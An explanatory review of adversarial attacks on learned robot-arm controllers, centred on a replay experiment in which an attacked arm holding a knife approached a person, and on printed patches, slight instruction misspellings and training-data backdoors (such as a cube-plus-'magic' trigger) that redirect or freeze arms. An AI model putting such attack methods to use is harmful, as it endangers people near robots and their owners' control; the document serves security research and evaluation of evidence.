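# Testing adversarial attacks on physical robot arms: trial design, repeated trials and the safety of replay experiments

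## How learned robot arms are controlled, attacked and tested

Adversarial testing of robot arms is a branch of AI security research. Experimenters disturb the camera images or written instruction that a learned controller works from, run the result on a real arm, and record whether the arm fails at its task or moves dangerously. The field is a few years old and its hardware experiments are small. In the best known, reported in *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an arm holding a knife pointed toward and approached a nearby person in 4 of 10 trials. The significance of that figure depends on how such an arm turns images into movement and how the disturbance reached the controller.

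### One control cycle

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint. The Franka Emika Panda, a common laboratory model, has seven joints. The last link carries a tool called the end effector, usually a two-fingered gripper, which can hold another tool such as a knife. Software can command each joint directly, or it can specify the end effector's next position and use a standard calculation called inverse kinematics to find the joint angles.

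A traditional robot arm follows a path that an engineer programmed in advance. A learned arm follows a policy, which is a program trained on examples to turn camera images, and often an instruction, into movement commands. For example, the instruction might be "Please cut the apple with a knife", the sample in *ANNIE*. One camera on the gripper and another beside the table each take a picture. The policy receives both pictures and the instruction, and outputs four numbers. Three set how far the end effector moves along each axis, and the fourth sets whether the gripper opens or closes. The arm makes that small movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

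Huang and colleagues write the cycle as two equations. In the first, a = policy(o, l), the policy gives an action from the current observation and the instruction. In the second, s′ = f(s, a), physics gives the next state of the world from the current state and the action. Neither equation contains a rule about people, so the policy keeps the knife away from a bystander only to the extent that it learned to from its training examples.

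Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs: large neural networks that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes a visual encoder that turns pixels into a compact description, a language model that combines that description with the instruction, and an action decoder that turns the result into commands. Developers first train the network on pictures and text from the internet, then on recorded demonstrations until it reproduces the demonstrated actions. Many of these demonstrations are made by people steering robots by remote control. OpenVLA, a freely downloadable VLA, has seven billion parameters, while the policies in *ANNIE* have between 10 million and 100 million.

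OpenVLA outputs seven numbers instead of four, because it also controls the rotation of the gripper about three axes. For each movement or rotation, it picks one of 256 values, much as a language model picks the next word. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) observe in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that neighbouring values differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that shifts the choice to the next value has almost no physical effect. This makes an attacker's job harder in one respect, because the attack has to shift the choice by many values.

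### Open loop and closed loop

A system runs in closed loop when the policy receives the result of each movement before it chooses the next one. It runs in open loop when the arm carries out commands fixed in advance. Most learned arms combine the two because large networks are slow. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that the VLA π0 aims at 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, but the first stage of its computation alone takes 46 milliseconds on a fast graphics card. The paper gives a time of 321 milliseconds for a version of OpenVLA that its developers had tuned for speed, long enough for sixteen commands at π0's target rate.

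The usual remedy is the action chunk, a run of future movements that the policy predicts from one set of pictures. The arm carries out the first part of the chunk, often about half, before the policy gets new pictures. *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (2026) describes the result as periodic closed-loop replanning with open-loop stretches in between. In simulations reported in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), a chunk of about one second worked best. An arm that carries out half of such a chunk moves for half a second on old information, and an end effector travelling at 25 centimetres a second covers about 12 centimetres in that time. The motors may still correct their own positions during this period, as *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes. These corrections keep the arm on its planned path but don't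 make it respond to a person who has just stepped into that path.

These timing settings can greatly affect performance. In the conveyor-belt trials of *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, one method picked the right cube off a fast belt in 13% of trials at 20 commands a second and in 93% at 30, with 15 trials at each setting. Looking and replanning more often did not always help. One trained policy barely moved at the start of each chunk, so when the experimenters made it replan sooner, it kept repeating the slow start and never moved past it. The study recommends evaluating the policy and its execution settings together. This should apply to attacks too, because two laboratories could attack the same policy with the same picture and get different motions if their execution settings differed.

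The loop also carries errors forward. A disturbed movement changes the next picture even if the attacker does nothing more, and Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, count this build-up of small errors among the main reasons why robots are hard to secure. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, put a bound on it. Take a reference path that ends where the attacker wants, and let δ be the gap between the arm's actual state and that path. After each step

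δ(next) ≤ α·δ(now) + L·ε,

where ε is the mismatch between the policy's action and the one that would follow the reference path, L measures how strongly actions change the state, and α measures how much the system stretches a gap that already exists. With α at 1.1, a gap from the first step could be almost seven times as wide twenty steps later. With α below 1 it shrinks. Early mismatches therefore matter most when α is above 1, and an attacker who wants a particular outcome has to keep ε small all along the path that the arm really takes.

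### What an attack changes

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a policy's input chosen to make the policy act wrongly. For images, finding one is usually treated as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the change that pushes the policy's action as far as possible from the correct one while keeping the size of the change under a fixed limit. A common limit caps how much any single pixel may change, so that a person would not notice the difference. Printed patches are instead limited to a small area, within which the pattern may look like anything.

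Attackers usually find the change with gradients. Here, a gradient lists how much the policy's output would shift if each pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same mathematics to reduce a network's errors by adjusting its internal numbers, whereas an attacker leaves those numbers fixed and changes the picture. The attacker computes the gradient, nudges every pixel slightly in the direction that moves the arm's command the wrong way, brings any pixel that has gone over the limit back within it, and repeats. Each nudge is tiny, but the effects add up over many thousands of pixels. Huang and colleagues used a standard form of this procedure, projected gradient descent. A patch has to work in many pictures and from many angles, so Wang and colleagues computed theirs over many images while randomly rotating and skewing it.

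Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the network's structure and all its internal numbers. This access is easy to get if the model is openly published. With black-box access, the attacker has only the inputs and outputs, as an ordinary user does. The attacker can then send the policy many pictures and watch its actions, or build the attack on a similar model and hope that it transfers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tries the first of these approaches alongside a white-box attack.

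Attacks made on one policy used to transfer poorly to others. In simulated tests by Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation Facing Threats*, the VLA LLaRA failed 14.0% of its tasks undisturbed, 17.4% with a black-box patch (made without access to the model's internals) and 94.5% with a white-box patch (made with that access). In *ANNIE*, a transferred attack on the policy ACT succeeded at a rate of 0.1 in simulation, compared with 0.5 for an attack with full access. Transfer has since improved. A patch that Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, made on one policy cut another's simulated success from 99% to about 42%. Attacks also differ in how much of the robot's run the attacker needs to record. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) criticizes earlier patch work for assuming that the attacker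 has recordings of whole runs, and builds its patches from the opening part only.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any departure from the correct action, while a targeted attack must cause a particular wrong action or outcome. Wang and colleagues built both kinds. Their untargeted attacks push the commanded movement far from the correct one or turn it in the wrong direction. Their targeted attack holds chosen numbers in the command at a value the attacker picks.

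Most papers summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attacked trials that meet the experimenter's definition of success, but these definitions vary considerably. Wang and colleagues mainly measure task failure. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the arm breaks a safety rule, for instance when the end effector enters a restricted area around a person while holding a dangerous tool. Puthumanaillam and colleagues require that the objects end up where the attacker wanted and that the original task fails. An arm that freezes in mid-air counts as a success under the first definition but not under the other two, so success rates from different papers cannot be compared directly.

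### How the disturbance gets in, and where to test it

A disturbance can reach the policy by four routes.

- **Edited image data.** The attacker alters the picture after the camera has taken it. Huang and colleagues suggest tampered camera hardware, the robot's memory, or the network link to a remote server that runs the policy. This route gives control over every pixel, but it presupposes a break-in.
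- **A printed patch or object.** The attacker leaves something in the camera's view and touches no software. It may be a flat print or, as in *UniTexture* (2026), a pattern tied to the surface of an object. Lighting, viewing angle and whatever stands in front of it all work against the attacker.
- **Interference with the sensor.** The attacker corrupts the signal before it becomes data, for example by aiming patterns of light at the camera. The safety survey by Li and colleagues describes a project called Phantom Menace that works this way.
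- **Altered instruction text.** The policy rereads its instruction at every replanning step, so one change acts throughout the run. Puthumanaillam and colleagues allow themselves only slight edits, such as "staove" for "stove", and never name the attacker's goal. In their lead example an edit of that order makes the robot put a bowl on a plate instead of the stove. Their success rate passed 90% on seven of nine VLAs.

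Researchers can test attacks in a simulator, in a physical replay or in a live test. A simulator is inexpensive and harmless, and it can automatically measure how close a simulated knife comes to a simulated person, but its physics and images are approximations. In a physical replay, experimenters compute the attack on recorded sensor data and then run the resulting movements on a real arm. In a live test, the disturbance acts on the policy while it controls the real arm in a closed loop. Much of the published work uses only simulation. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists AttackVLA, VLA-Fool and FreezeVLA, three well-known attack projects from 2025, as simulation only, and the patch study UPA-RFAS as also using a real robot.

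### A short history

*AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) tells part of the history of these attacks, which began with image classifiers. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues described changes to a picture, too small for a person to notice, that made a network name the wrong object. By 2018 other researchers had printed patterns that fooled such networks through a camera. Work on robots began with grasping. In 2019 a group designed objects that are hard to pick up from any angle, and in 2024 Alharthi and Brandão fooled a network that scores possible grasps, in one version by changing a single pixel. *AdvGrasp* objects that fooling such a network need not spoil the grasp, because the scores are unreliable to begin with, and it shows a highly rated grasp failing and a poorly rated one holding. Attacks on VLAs date from 2024, when *Manipulation Facing Threats* appeared in September and the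 patch study by Wang, Han and colleagues in November. Work on instruction text and on safety violations followed in 2025. Researchers have since moved on to patches that transfer between policies and to world action models, which predict how the scene will change as well as what the arm should do.

### Three disputed questions

A security researcher can fairly say that one dangerous motion shows the weakness exists, but an experimental roboticist will ask how often that motion occurs and how often the arm would have made it without an attack. Small numbers of trials are normal in this work. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* reports 15 to 20 real trials per setting and cautions against relying on small differences.

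A separate dispute is whether the motion would hurt anyone. Huang and colleagues' rule for dangerous tools sets a minimum distance between the end effector and a person. Distance is a reasonable warning sign, but injury also depends on speed, force, what the gripper holds, and whether another part of the machine stops the arm first. Ma and colleagues stress that the same action can be safe in one physical state and hazardous in another. Machine-safety engineers therefore want measurements on the complete machine.

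The third question is whether a replay can substitute for a live attack. In a replay, the arm carries out commands computed from previously recorded pictures, so its movements cannot affect later commands. Puthumanaillam and colleagues argue that instruction attacks should not be judged on prerecorded pictures, because every disturbed movement produces a view that the recording does not contain. A live policy might steer the knife back to the apple or drift further toward the person, and we cannot tell which from the replay alone.

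## The knife experiment: ten replays of a recorded attack

Huang and colleagues released *ANNIE* in September 2025, partly because they thought earlier research was wrong to count any task failure as a success for the attacker. They defined three classes of safety violation (of distance, speed and collision limits), built simulated scenes where these might occur, and designed an attack to cause them. The knife trial takes up only two short paragraphs at the end of the paper, and most of what we know about the attack comes from the simulations.

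### Choosing a harmful direction

Someone attacking an image classifier can aim for any label except the right one, but the pictures in a robot's run have no such labels. The attacker wants the knife to end up near the person many pictures later, and has to work out which way the arm should move now. A direction chosen at the start may be useless once the arm or the person has moved.

Huang and colleagues handle this with a helper network called the attack leader model. It takes the images from both cameras and a code for the desired type of violation, and outputs a direction and a strength. The direction has four entries, one for each number in the policy's command, and each is −1, 0 or +1. For example, [0, 1, −1, 0] means more movement along the y axis, less along the z axis, and no change to the x axis or the gripper. The strength sets the size of the change.

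The attack then handles each picture in four steps:

1. The policy processes the unaltered picture and gives its normal action, a.
2. The leader model proposes a change to that action, Δa.
3. Adding the two gives the action that the attacker wants, ã = a + Δa.
4. Projected gradient descent alters the picture until the policy's output moves toward ã.

If δ is the alteration so far, each round of the last step computes

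δ ← Proj(δ + α·sign(∇L)),

where ∇L is the gradient of a score L with respect to the pixels, α is the size of each nudge, and Proj trims any pixel that has gone over the limit ε. The paper doesn't define L here. For the formula to work as printed, L has to rise as the policy's action gets closer to ã. The text gives no value for ε either, so a reader can't tell how visible the changes were.

Each scene needed its own leader model, trained on about 240 recorded sequences that pair what the robot observed with guidance on how to move to break the rule. The leader models worked in scenes they had been trained on but performed poorly on new tasks, even after training on a mixture of scenes. An attacker therefore needs both the policy's internal numbers and a good supply of examples from a scene much like the victim's.

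An attacker may not need to alter every picture, though. In one scene with a policy called Baku, an adaptive version of the attack altered about one picture in three, mostly early in the run, and succeeded about as often as the version that alters every picture (1.0). The knife trial used the version that alters every picture, which requires the most access.

### Nine simulated scenes

The simulations used a Panda arm fixed to a marble platform, with 20 test sequences per scene. Huang and colleagues attacked two policies: ACT, which predicts action chunks, and Baku, which was designed to learn many tasks at once. For each scene, the table gives the share of attacked runs that broke the scene's rule.

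| Task | Rule | Baku | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the apple with a knife | Distance | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Open the canned food | Distance | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Open the box with scissors | Distance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Place the cup on a plate | Speed or grip | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Put the fork near a plate | Speed or grip | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Put the apple on a plate | Speed or grip | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Put the sponge in the sink | Collision | 0.8 | 1.0 |
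| Pour wine into a cup | Collision | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Take the coffee | Collision | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The rates range from 10% to 100%, and tasks under the same rule can differ widely. Baku broke the speed-or-grip rule in every attacked run with the fork but in only 10% of those with the cup. An average over such different tasks is a poor guide to any one of them. The paper's averages are also inconsistent. Its introduction gives 52% for the distance scenes and 67% for the speed scenes, but the task figures average 72% and 52%. The collision scenes average 50% either way. The overall average hardly changes (56% as stated, 58% from the tasks), so the discrepancy doesn't undermine the claim that the attack often works, but the class averages need checking before anyone quotes them.

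ACT is the most relevant policy here because the knife trial also used it. In the simulated apple-cutting runs, it broke the distance rule half the time, but its movements stayed smooth. On a measure of how sharply the arm changes direction between consecutive actions, ACT scored 0.02 and Baku scored 0.73. Smooth motion helps an attacker because a simple limit on acceleration is less likely to catch it. The attack reduced ACT's task successes by only 40%, while Baku lost all of its successes, so ACT may have cut the apple in some of the runs where the knife came too close.

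The plotted paths are harder to reconcile with that 50%. ACT's path under attack lay almost on top of its normal path, while Baku's veered away. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that ACT is robust. But if such a small shift broke the distance rule, the normal path must already have run close to the restricted area, and the arm might sometimes have entered it without an attack. The text also doesn't say which task the plots show, so they may come from a different one. The violation rate without an attack would have cleared this up, but the paper doesn't report it.

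The paper suggests that Baku was easier to manipulate than ACT because of how each policy scales its actions. Baku scales them by the smallest and largest values in its training data, and ACT by the mean and standard deviation. A few extreme movements in the data can greatly widen Baku's range, so that a small shift in the network's output becomes a large movement of the arm. This explanation is plausible, but the paper reports no test in which the two policies swapped scaling methods, and they differ in other ways too.

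### Does the aim matter?

Comparison runs help to separate the effect of aiming the arm from the effect of merely disturbing it. The attack succeeded at a rate of 0.1 when it pushed the arm in random directions, 0.3 when it pushed in a fixed direction toward the person, and 0.5 when it used the leader model. The paper doesn't name the task or the policy for these runs, although 0.5 matches ACT's result for apple cutting.

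If each setting had 20 runs, as in the main tests, these rates correspond to 2, 6 and 10 violations. Chance could easily produce the gap between 6 and 10, so it is uncertain whether the leader model is better than a fixed direction. Chance would rarely produce the gap between 2 and 10, which is the best evidence in the paper that the attack causes the violations. The runs with random directions aren't a benign control, because the policy still received altered pictures. But they suggest that the arm seldom strayed into the restricted area unless something steered it there, which lessens the worry about ACT's normal path.

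The transferred black-box attack on ACT also had a success rate of 0.1, no better than pushing the arm at random. It is therefore weak evidence that an attacker without access to the model could do much with this method, although Huang and colleagues say the result still validates the design.

### The trial on a real arm

The team ran the hardware test on a UR3, a small six-jointed arm with a reach of about half a metre, mounted on a mobile base. It had a two-fingered gripper and two depth cameras. They trained ACT on real-world data and chose the instruction "cutting an apple". They then applied the attack to every picture in recorded sequences of pictures and actions, and replayed the result on the arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the knife pointed toward a nearby person and approached them. According to the caption to their photographs, the knife first headed for the apple, then turned and approached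 the person.

The similarity between 4 in 10 on hardware and the simulated rate of 0.5 does not show that the simulation predicted the hardware result. The two experiments had little in common besides the task and the type of policy. They used different arms, cameras and training data, and the simulation counted entries into a restricted area, while the hardware experiment counted approaches. Ten trials are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

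In the trial, the attack worked on pictures from real cameras and a real arm carried out the resulting motion, neither of which the simulations could test. The team altered the recordings directly, without breaking into a camera or network, so the trial tested how the policy responds to altered pictures but not how hard it would be for an attacker to insert them.

### What the account leaves out

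The most important omission is a benign control. The text doesn't report how often the knife approached the person when the pictures were unaltered, or how often this version of ACT managed to cut the apple. A poorly trained policy can move the knife erratically, sometimes toward a person nearby. Ten unattacked runs would have taken little effort. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) tests a different kind of attack, in which the attacker corrupts the policy during training so that a particular cue triggers the wrong behaviour. It lists both normal and attacked results for two real arms, with ten runs of each. On a FANUC arm, normal sorting succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and the attack in 9 of 10. Only two normal runs failed, so the attacker's wrong placement can have happened by accident in at most two of them. Without reported control runs, readers can't set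 a similar limit on how often the knife approached the person by accident.

The text also doesn't give a distance or a speed. The simulator measured the gap automatically, but the paper describes the real arm's result only as "point toward and approach", without stating a threshold or who judged the trials. That description would fit a blade that stopped five centimetres from someone's hand, or one that swung toward them and stopped well short. In their survey, Ma and colleagues credit *ANNIE* with tying attacks to physical limits such as speed and separation distance. This is true of the simulations, but the paper reports no such limits for the hardware trials.

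The word "turn" is also unclear. None of the four numbers in the simulated policy's command rotates the tool. If the UR3 used the same format, the policy could not directly rotate the knife to point at anyone, and "turn" may just mean that the knife's path bent toward the person. The real arm may instead have used another format, such as joint commands, which the method could support according to the paper. The distinction matters because a knife that swings round to point at someone is a different hazard from one that moves sideways.

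The text also doesn't describe any safety precautions. It doesn't identify the "nearby human", say how far away they stood, or mention a blunted blade, a locked base or an operator ready to press a stop button, though the team may have used all of these. Other groups have reported more detail about less dangerous experiments. Puthumanaillam and colleagues used a small tabletop arm to move ordinary objects. They returned it to the same pose before each run, kept the same calibration throughout, and had an operator beside it to stop any unsafe motion. *PASA-KV* (2026), a study of attacks on world action models, states that its physical trials stayed within a predefined set of tasks and that it involved no human-subject study.

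Finally, it isn't clear whether the ten trials were separate recordings, each attacked and replayed once, or repeats of a single recording. The plural "sequences" in the text favours separate recordings, as does the result. An arm like the UR3 repeats a fixed set of commands to within a fraction of a millimetre, so ten runs of one stored motion should have ended the same way nearly every time. The split of four and six suggests that something changed between trials, perhaps the recording, the starting position or where the person stood.

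Each simulated scene needed its own leader model, and these models performed poorly on unfamiliar tasks. The real kitchen scene presumably needed one too, but the paper also doesn't say whether the team trained it on real recordings or reused the one from the simulator.

### Two readings of "replay"

According to the paper, the team applied the attack to the collected sequences and would then "replay them on the physical robot". "Them" could refer to stored commands or to altered pictures.

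If they replayed stored commands, they ran the altered pictures through ACT beforehand, saved the resulting actions, and sent them to the arm. In that case, ACT was not running during the trial, and the arm would have made the same movements even if the apple, the person and both cameras had been removed from the room.

If the team replayed altered pictures, ACT was running while the arm moved, but it received the altered recording instead of the live camera feed. For a policy that uses only pictures, this makes almost no difference, because the same pictures lead to the same commands. But ACT's original design also uses the arm's current joint positions. If the team kept that input and connected it to the real arm, the control loop was partly closed, because the policy had current information about the arm but not about the person. Small differences in the starting position could then have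 changed later commands, which could also explain why similar trials produced four approaches and six misses.

In both cases, the knife would have gone to the same place even if the person had stepped away. Huang and colleagues link to a public code repository, and a replay script or a log of the commands sent to the arm would show which version they ran.

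## The security researchers' case: a few successes on hardware prove a weakness

A security researcher may not care much whether the knife approached the person in 4 trials or in 2. To report a vulnerability is to claim that an attacker could supply an input that makes the robot do something its owner would forbid. One working example proves that claim, even if six other trials fail. Software companies already reason this way when someone sends them a file that lets an intruder take over a computer. They repair the program even if the file works on only one machine in ten.

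### Why a low success rate can be enough

An attacker can try again. If each attempt works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The lowest true rate compatible with the knife result is about 12%. At that rate, ten attempts would produce at least one approach 72% of the time, and twenty attempts 92% of the time. If an attacker leaves a printed patch beside a robot that repeats one task all day, these attempts happen without further work. But the attempts may not be independent. If the attack always works in one scene out of eight and never in the others, repeating it in the wrong scene won't help unless the attacker changes something.

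Attackers can choose where to place a patch. In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested the policy π0 with the same patch in different places. π0 completed 77% of its tasks with the patch at the lower right of the table and 24% with the patch under the object it had to handle. An average over random positions would understate the threat from an attacker who knew this. In tasks with two objects, the team also moved the patch from the first object to the second. In 253 of 290 failed runs with one version of the patch, the robot still handled the first object correctly, so an attacker could largely choose which step to spoil.

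Attacks also improve, so a policy's resistance to one year's attacks is weak evidence that it will resist the next year's. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran many published attacks under the same conditions. One patch attack made OpenVLA fail every simulated task but made another policy, π0-fast, fail only 25% of them. The researchers judged π0-fast the most robust of the three policies they tested. In 2026, *Hidden in Plain Sight* introduced DURA, an attack that made π0-fast fail every simulated task.

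All of these figures come from simulators, which is why a few runs on hardware are such important evidence. Simulated images have no printing errors, glare or camera noise, so an attack that works on them might only exploit a quirk of the rendering. A success on a real arm rules out that explanation. It proves a usable weakness only if the attack caused the outcome and an attacker could carry it out outside the laboratory.

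### Printed patches

Wang and colleagues put a printed patch in view of a webcam filming a UR10e, an industrial arm with six joints. For each number in the arm's command, the patch pushes the policy toward whichever end of the permitted range is farther from the correct value. The team chose this aim because larger commands tend to produce more violent motion. In 100 trials, the robot failed its task about 43% of the time, compared with up to 100% in simulation.

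Wang and colleagues describe three tasks for this experiment in their main results (grasping, placement and manipulation) but list four in the introduction and supplement: putting a carrot on a plate, putting corn on a plate, putting a carrot in a bowl and turning a pot upright. They may only have grouped the tasks differently. More importantly, they counted only tasks that the robot managed without the patch, according to the supplement.

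The rule makes sense, because a robot that can't lift a carrot can't be used to test the patch, but it doesn't replace a control. A policy that succeeds in 80% of ordinary attempts will pass the initial check most of the time and still fail one in five later attempts without the patch. In the team's simulations, the unattacked policies failed 23.5% of their tasks on average. The team doesn't report this figure for the real arm, so some of the 43% may be ordinary failures.

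*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* provides the missing comparison with patch-free runs. The team ran OpenVLA on a ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro arm with an overhead camera and mounted the patch, an 18-centimetre printed square, upright in the workspace. They ran each of two tasks 50 times without the patch and 50 times with it. With the patch, success fell from 72% to 12% (36 runs to 6) at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% (29 runs to 4) at moving a toy tiger between two bowls. The robot often failed even without the patch, but chance can't plausibly explain drops this large.

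Wang, Li and Xu (2026) then reproduced the weakness while testing a defence, in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They ran OpenVLA on a WidowX arm and told it to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. They used one of the 2024 attacks by Wang and colleagues, so a published attack worked in a different laboratory and on a different arm. This is stronger evidence that the weakness exists than another hundred runs on the first arm would be. Liu and colleagues also printed their patches and report that both versions disrupted a real robot's tasks.

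These comparisons show that the patch caused the failures, but they don't show that its carefully computed pattern did. Any large, unfamiliar object might confuse a policy. The hardware results above include no runs with an ordinary picture of the same size, and simulations that do include them give very different answers:

- Wang and colleagues found that a patch of random noise raised the average failure rate from 23.5% to 28.3%.
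- *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that an ordinary-looking patch raised it from 23.5% to 39.5%.
- Liu and colleagues found that a random patch under the target object cut one policy's success from 95.5% to 62.25%. Their best computed patch cut it to 32.5%, so the random pattern accounts for about half of the total drop.

A security researcher can reply that this makes no difference to the robot's owner. If any garish square can stop the arm, the attacker needs less skill and the weakness is worse. In simulation, Wang, Li and Xu found that adding the image of a second robot arm to the scene cut OpenVLA's success rate from 53–78%, depending on the group of tasks, to 1–7%. The reply is right that the robot is vulnerable, but the diagnosis is different. A policy that fails whenever something odd is in view has a general reliability problem, which could show up without any attacker.

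### Switching the patch on and off

The DURA experiment used a different kind of control. A Franka arm, watched by one fixed camera, had to put a slice of bread into a basket. Without a patch, it completed the task. When the team put the printed patch in view, the arm stopped moving. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. The instruction and the policy's weights stayed the same throughout.

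Researchers in medicine and psychology call this a reversal design. It lets a single run serve as its own control. Learned policies sometimes stall by themselves, so a single stop after a patch appears is weak evidence that the patch caused it. The lighting may have changed, or the policy may have reached a position it handles badly. To explain the whole sequence, such a cause would have to appear, vanish and reappear in step with the patch. If there were a one-in-five chance that the arm happened to stop or restart each time the patch was added or removed, three well-timed changes in a row would occur by coincidence less than 1% of the time.

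Reversal works well here because the attack freezes the arm. The bread, the basket and the gripper stay where they were, so the robot faces almost the same scene after each change. If the attack had made the arm drop the bread on the floor, removing the patch would not have restored the scene. The design also relies on the effect ending when the patch is removed. If the effect persisted, the periods without the patch would no longer show the policy's normal behaviour. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) is about persistent adversarial effects in VLA policies.

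The main account of the DURA experiment doesn't give the number of runs or identify the policy that drove the arm. The experiment also compared the patch only with no patch. Replacing the patch with an ordinary picture of the same size, in the same place, would have tested whether the pattern itself caused the effect. Even so, a few clear reversals in the arm's behavior when the patch is added or removed are better evidence of cause than many more attacked runs with no comparison.

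Wang, Li and Xu did something similar by switching off the patch's influence while leaving the patch in place. Their defence uses the sensors in the robot's joints, which a printed pattern can't alter, to calculate where the arm should appear in the picture, and compares this with where the policy's visual network detects the robot. Many patches that work across tasks make the network detect robot-like features in the wrong place, and Wang and colleagues had already noticed that some of their patches looked like robot joints. When the two locations differ, the defence stops the network from using the suspicious part of the picture. It flagged all 20 attacked runs, and the robot completed 16 of them, up from 5. This is good evidence that the failures came from how the network processed the patch, and not from the print blocking the arm or casting a shadow.

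### A textured ball and hidden triggers

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, replaced the flat patch with a 3D-printed ball with a radius of 3 centimetres. They left it in the workspace of a two-armed Aloha robot and measured how often two policies, RDT and π0, succeeded at five tasks. The average success rate fell from 43.2% to 17.6% with RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% with π0.

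The paper also gives "transfer rates" of 81.4% and 82.2%, which its text wrongly describes as drops in the success rate. The table shows that they are the drop on the real robot divided by the drop in simulation. For example, the ball reduced RDT's success at grabbing a roller by 39 percentage points in simulation and by 32 points in reality, and 32/39 is 82%. The drops on the real robot average 25.6 and 31.8 points.

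Even when read correctly, this ratio is a poor measure, because the real robot succeeded less often even without the attack, which left fewer successes to spoil. Relative to normal performance on the same five tasks, the attack was at least as effective on hardware as in simulation. The ball spoiled 59% of RDT's successes on the real robot and 54% in simulation. For π0, the figures are 53% and 51%.

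These numbers are surprisingly regular, though. The ten drops on hardware, one for each task and policy, are all within about one point of 82% of the corresponding simulated drop. Even with 100 runs per condition, chance alone would typically shift a drop by five or six points. Yang and colleagues don't explain this regularity or report how many real runs they did, and they report no runs with a plain ball. Their hardware results therefore deserve less weight than the 50-run comparisons on the ROKAE arm.

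In AttackVLA, Li, Zhao and colleagues tested three attacks on a Franka arm driven by π0-fast. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists AttackVLA as simulation only, despite these trials. AttackVLA reports a total of 200 trials but doesn't make clear whether that is for each attack or for all three combined.

The first attack was a printed patch that Li, Zhao and colleagues had computed in simulation. The robot failed its task in 42.5% of attacked trials, but the main text doesn't report how often the unmodified policy failed without the patch. The nearest comparison is another version of π0-fast, which the team had deliberately tampered with and ran on the same arm. It failed 40% of its tasks even when nothing triggered the tampering. If the unmodified policy was no better, the patch may have barely raised the failure rate. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge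 when discussing their simulations that a failure may come from the attack or from the model's own limitations.

The other two attacks were backdoors, planted through altered examples in the training data. One made the gripper open when a blue cube was in view and succeeded in 20% of trials. The other, BackdoorVLA, needed both the cube and the word "magic" in the instruction. It made the arm carry out a different task chosen by the attacker, such as putting a piece of fried chicken on a plate, and succeeded in 50% of trials. This 50% is more convincing than the patch's 42.5%, even though the tampered policy was poor at its normal work. A poor policy often fails but rarely completes the attacker's task by accident, so an experiment that measures such a specific outcome depends less on a control.

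The most reliable attack on hardware comes from *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*. The team trained ACT, the type of policy used in the knife trial, on demonstrations that included five altered ones. The attack was meant to make the arm drop a screw or a piece of solder wire while lifting it whenever a trigger, a common workshop object, was at the edge of the scene. Across two tasks on both of the study's arms, a FANUC and an xArm, it worked in 36 of 40 runs with the trigger in view. Without the trigger, the same policies performed the task normally in 37 of 40 runs.

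### What access the attacker needs

In all of these studies, the researchers gave themselves the access their attack required. None tested how hard that access would be to obtain, so any estimate of how plausible the attacks are is a judgement.

| Route | Needed in advance | Needed at the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Edited camera data (the knife trial) | The policy's internal numbers and about 240 recorded sequences from a similar scene | Control of the camera, memory or network link during the run |
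| Patch from a public model | The published model that the victim adapted | A print in the camera's view |
| Patch from part of a run | Some of the model's internal data, and by default 40 recorded frames with the arm's positions | A print in the camera's view |
| Patch from queries | Up to 204,800 answers from the policy | A print in the camera's view |
| Textured ball | Working copies of the policies in a simulator and about a week of computing | A ball in the camera's view |
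| Hidden trigger | A few altered demonstrations in the training data | An ordinary object in the camera's view, and for BackdoorVLA also a word in the instruction |

Although editing the camera data is the most demanding route, the break-in that Huang and colleagues assume is believable. The partial-observation study cites known weaknesses in the Robot Operating System, which many robots use to pass messages between their components. But an intruder who can rewrite the pictures can often rewrite the motor commands too, and so would not need to fool the policy. The attack makes most sense when the camera is easier to reach than the motors, for instance if pictures travel over a poorly protected network while the commands stay inside the robot. The attacker would also have to finish altering each picture before the policy received it. The knife trial avoided this time limit by using recordings.

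An attacker needs only a moment near the robot to place a printed patch, with no break-in. Getting that close is easy in a shop or a shared laboratory and harder in a fenced factory cell. The patch can also be conspicuous. The partial-observation study used an 18-centimetre square, which staff might notice and remove. DURA addresses this by using an image generator to keep the patch looking like a normal picture.

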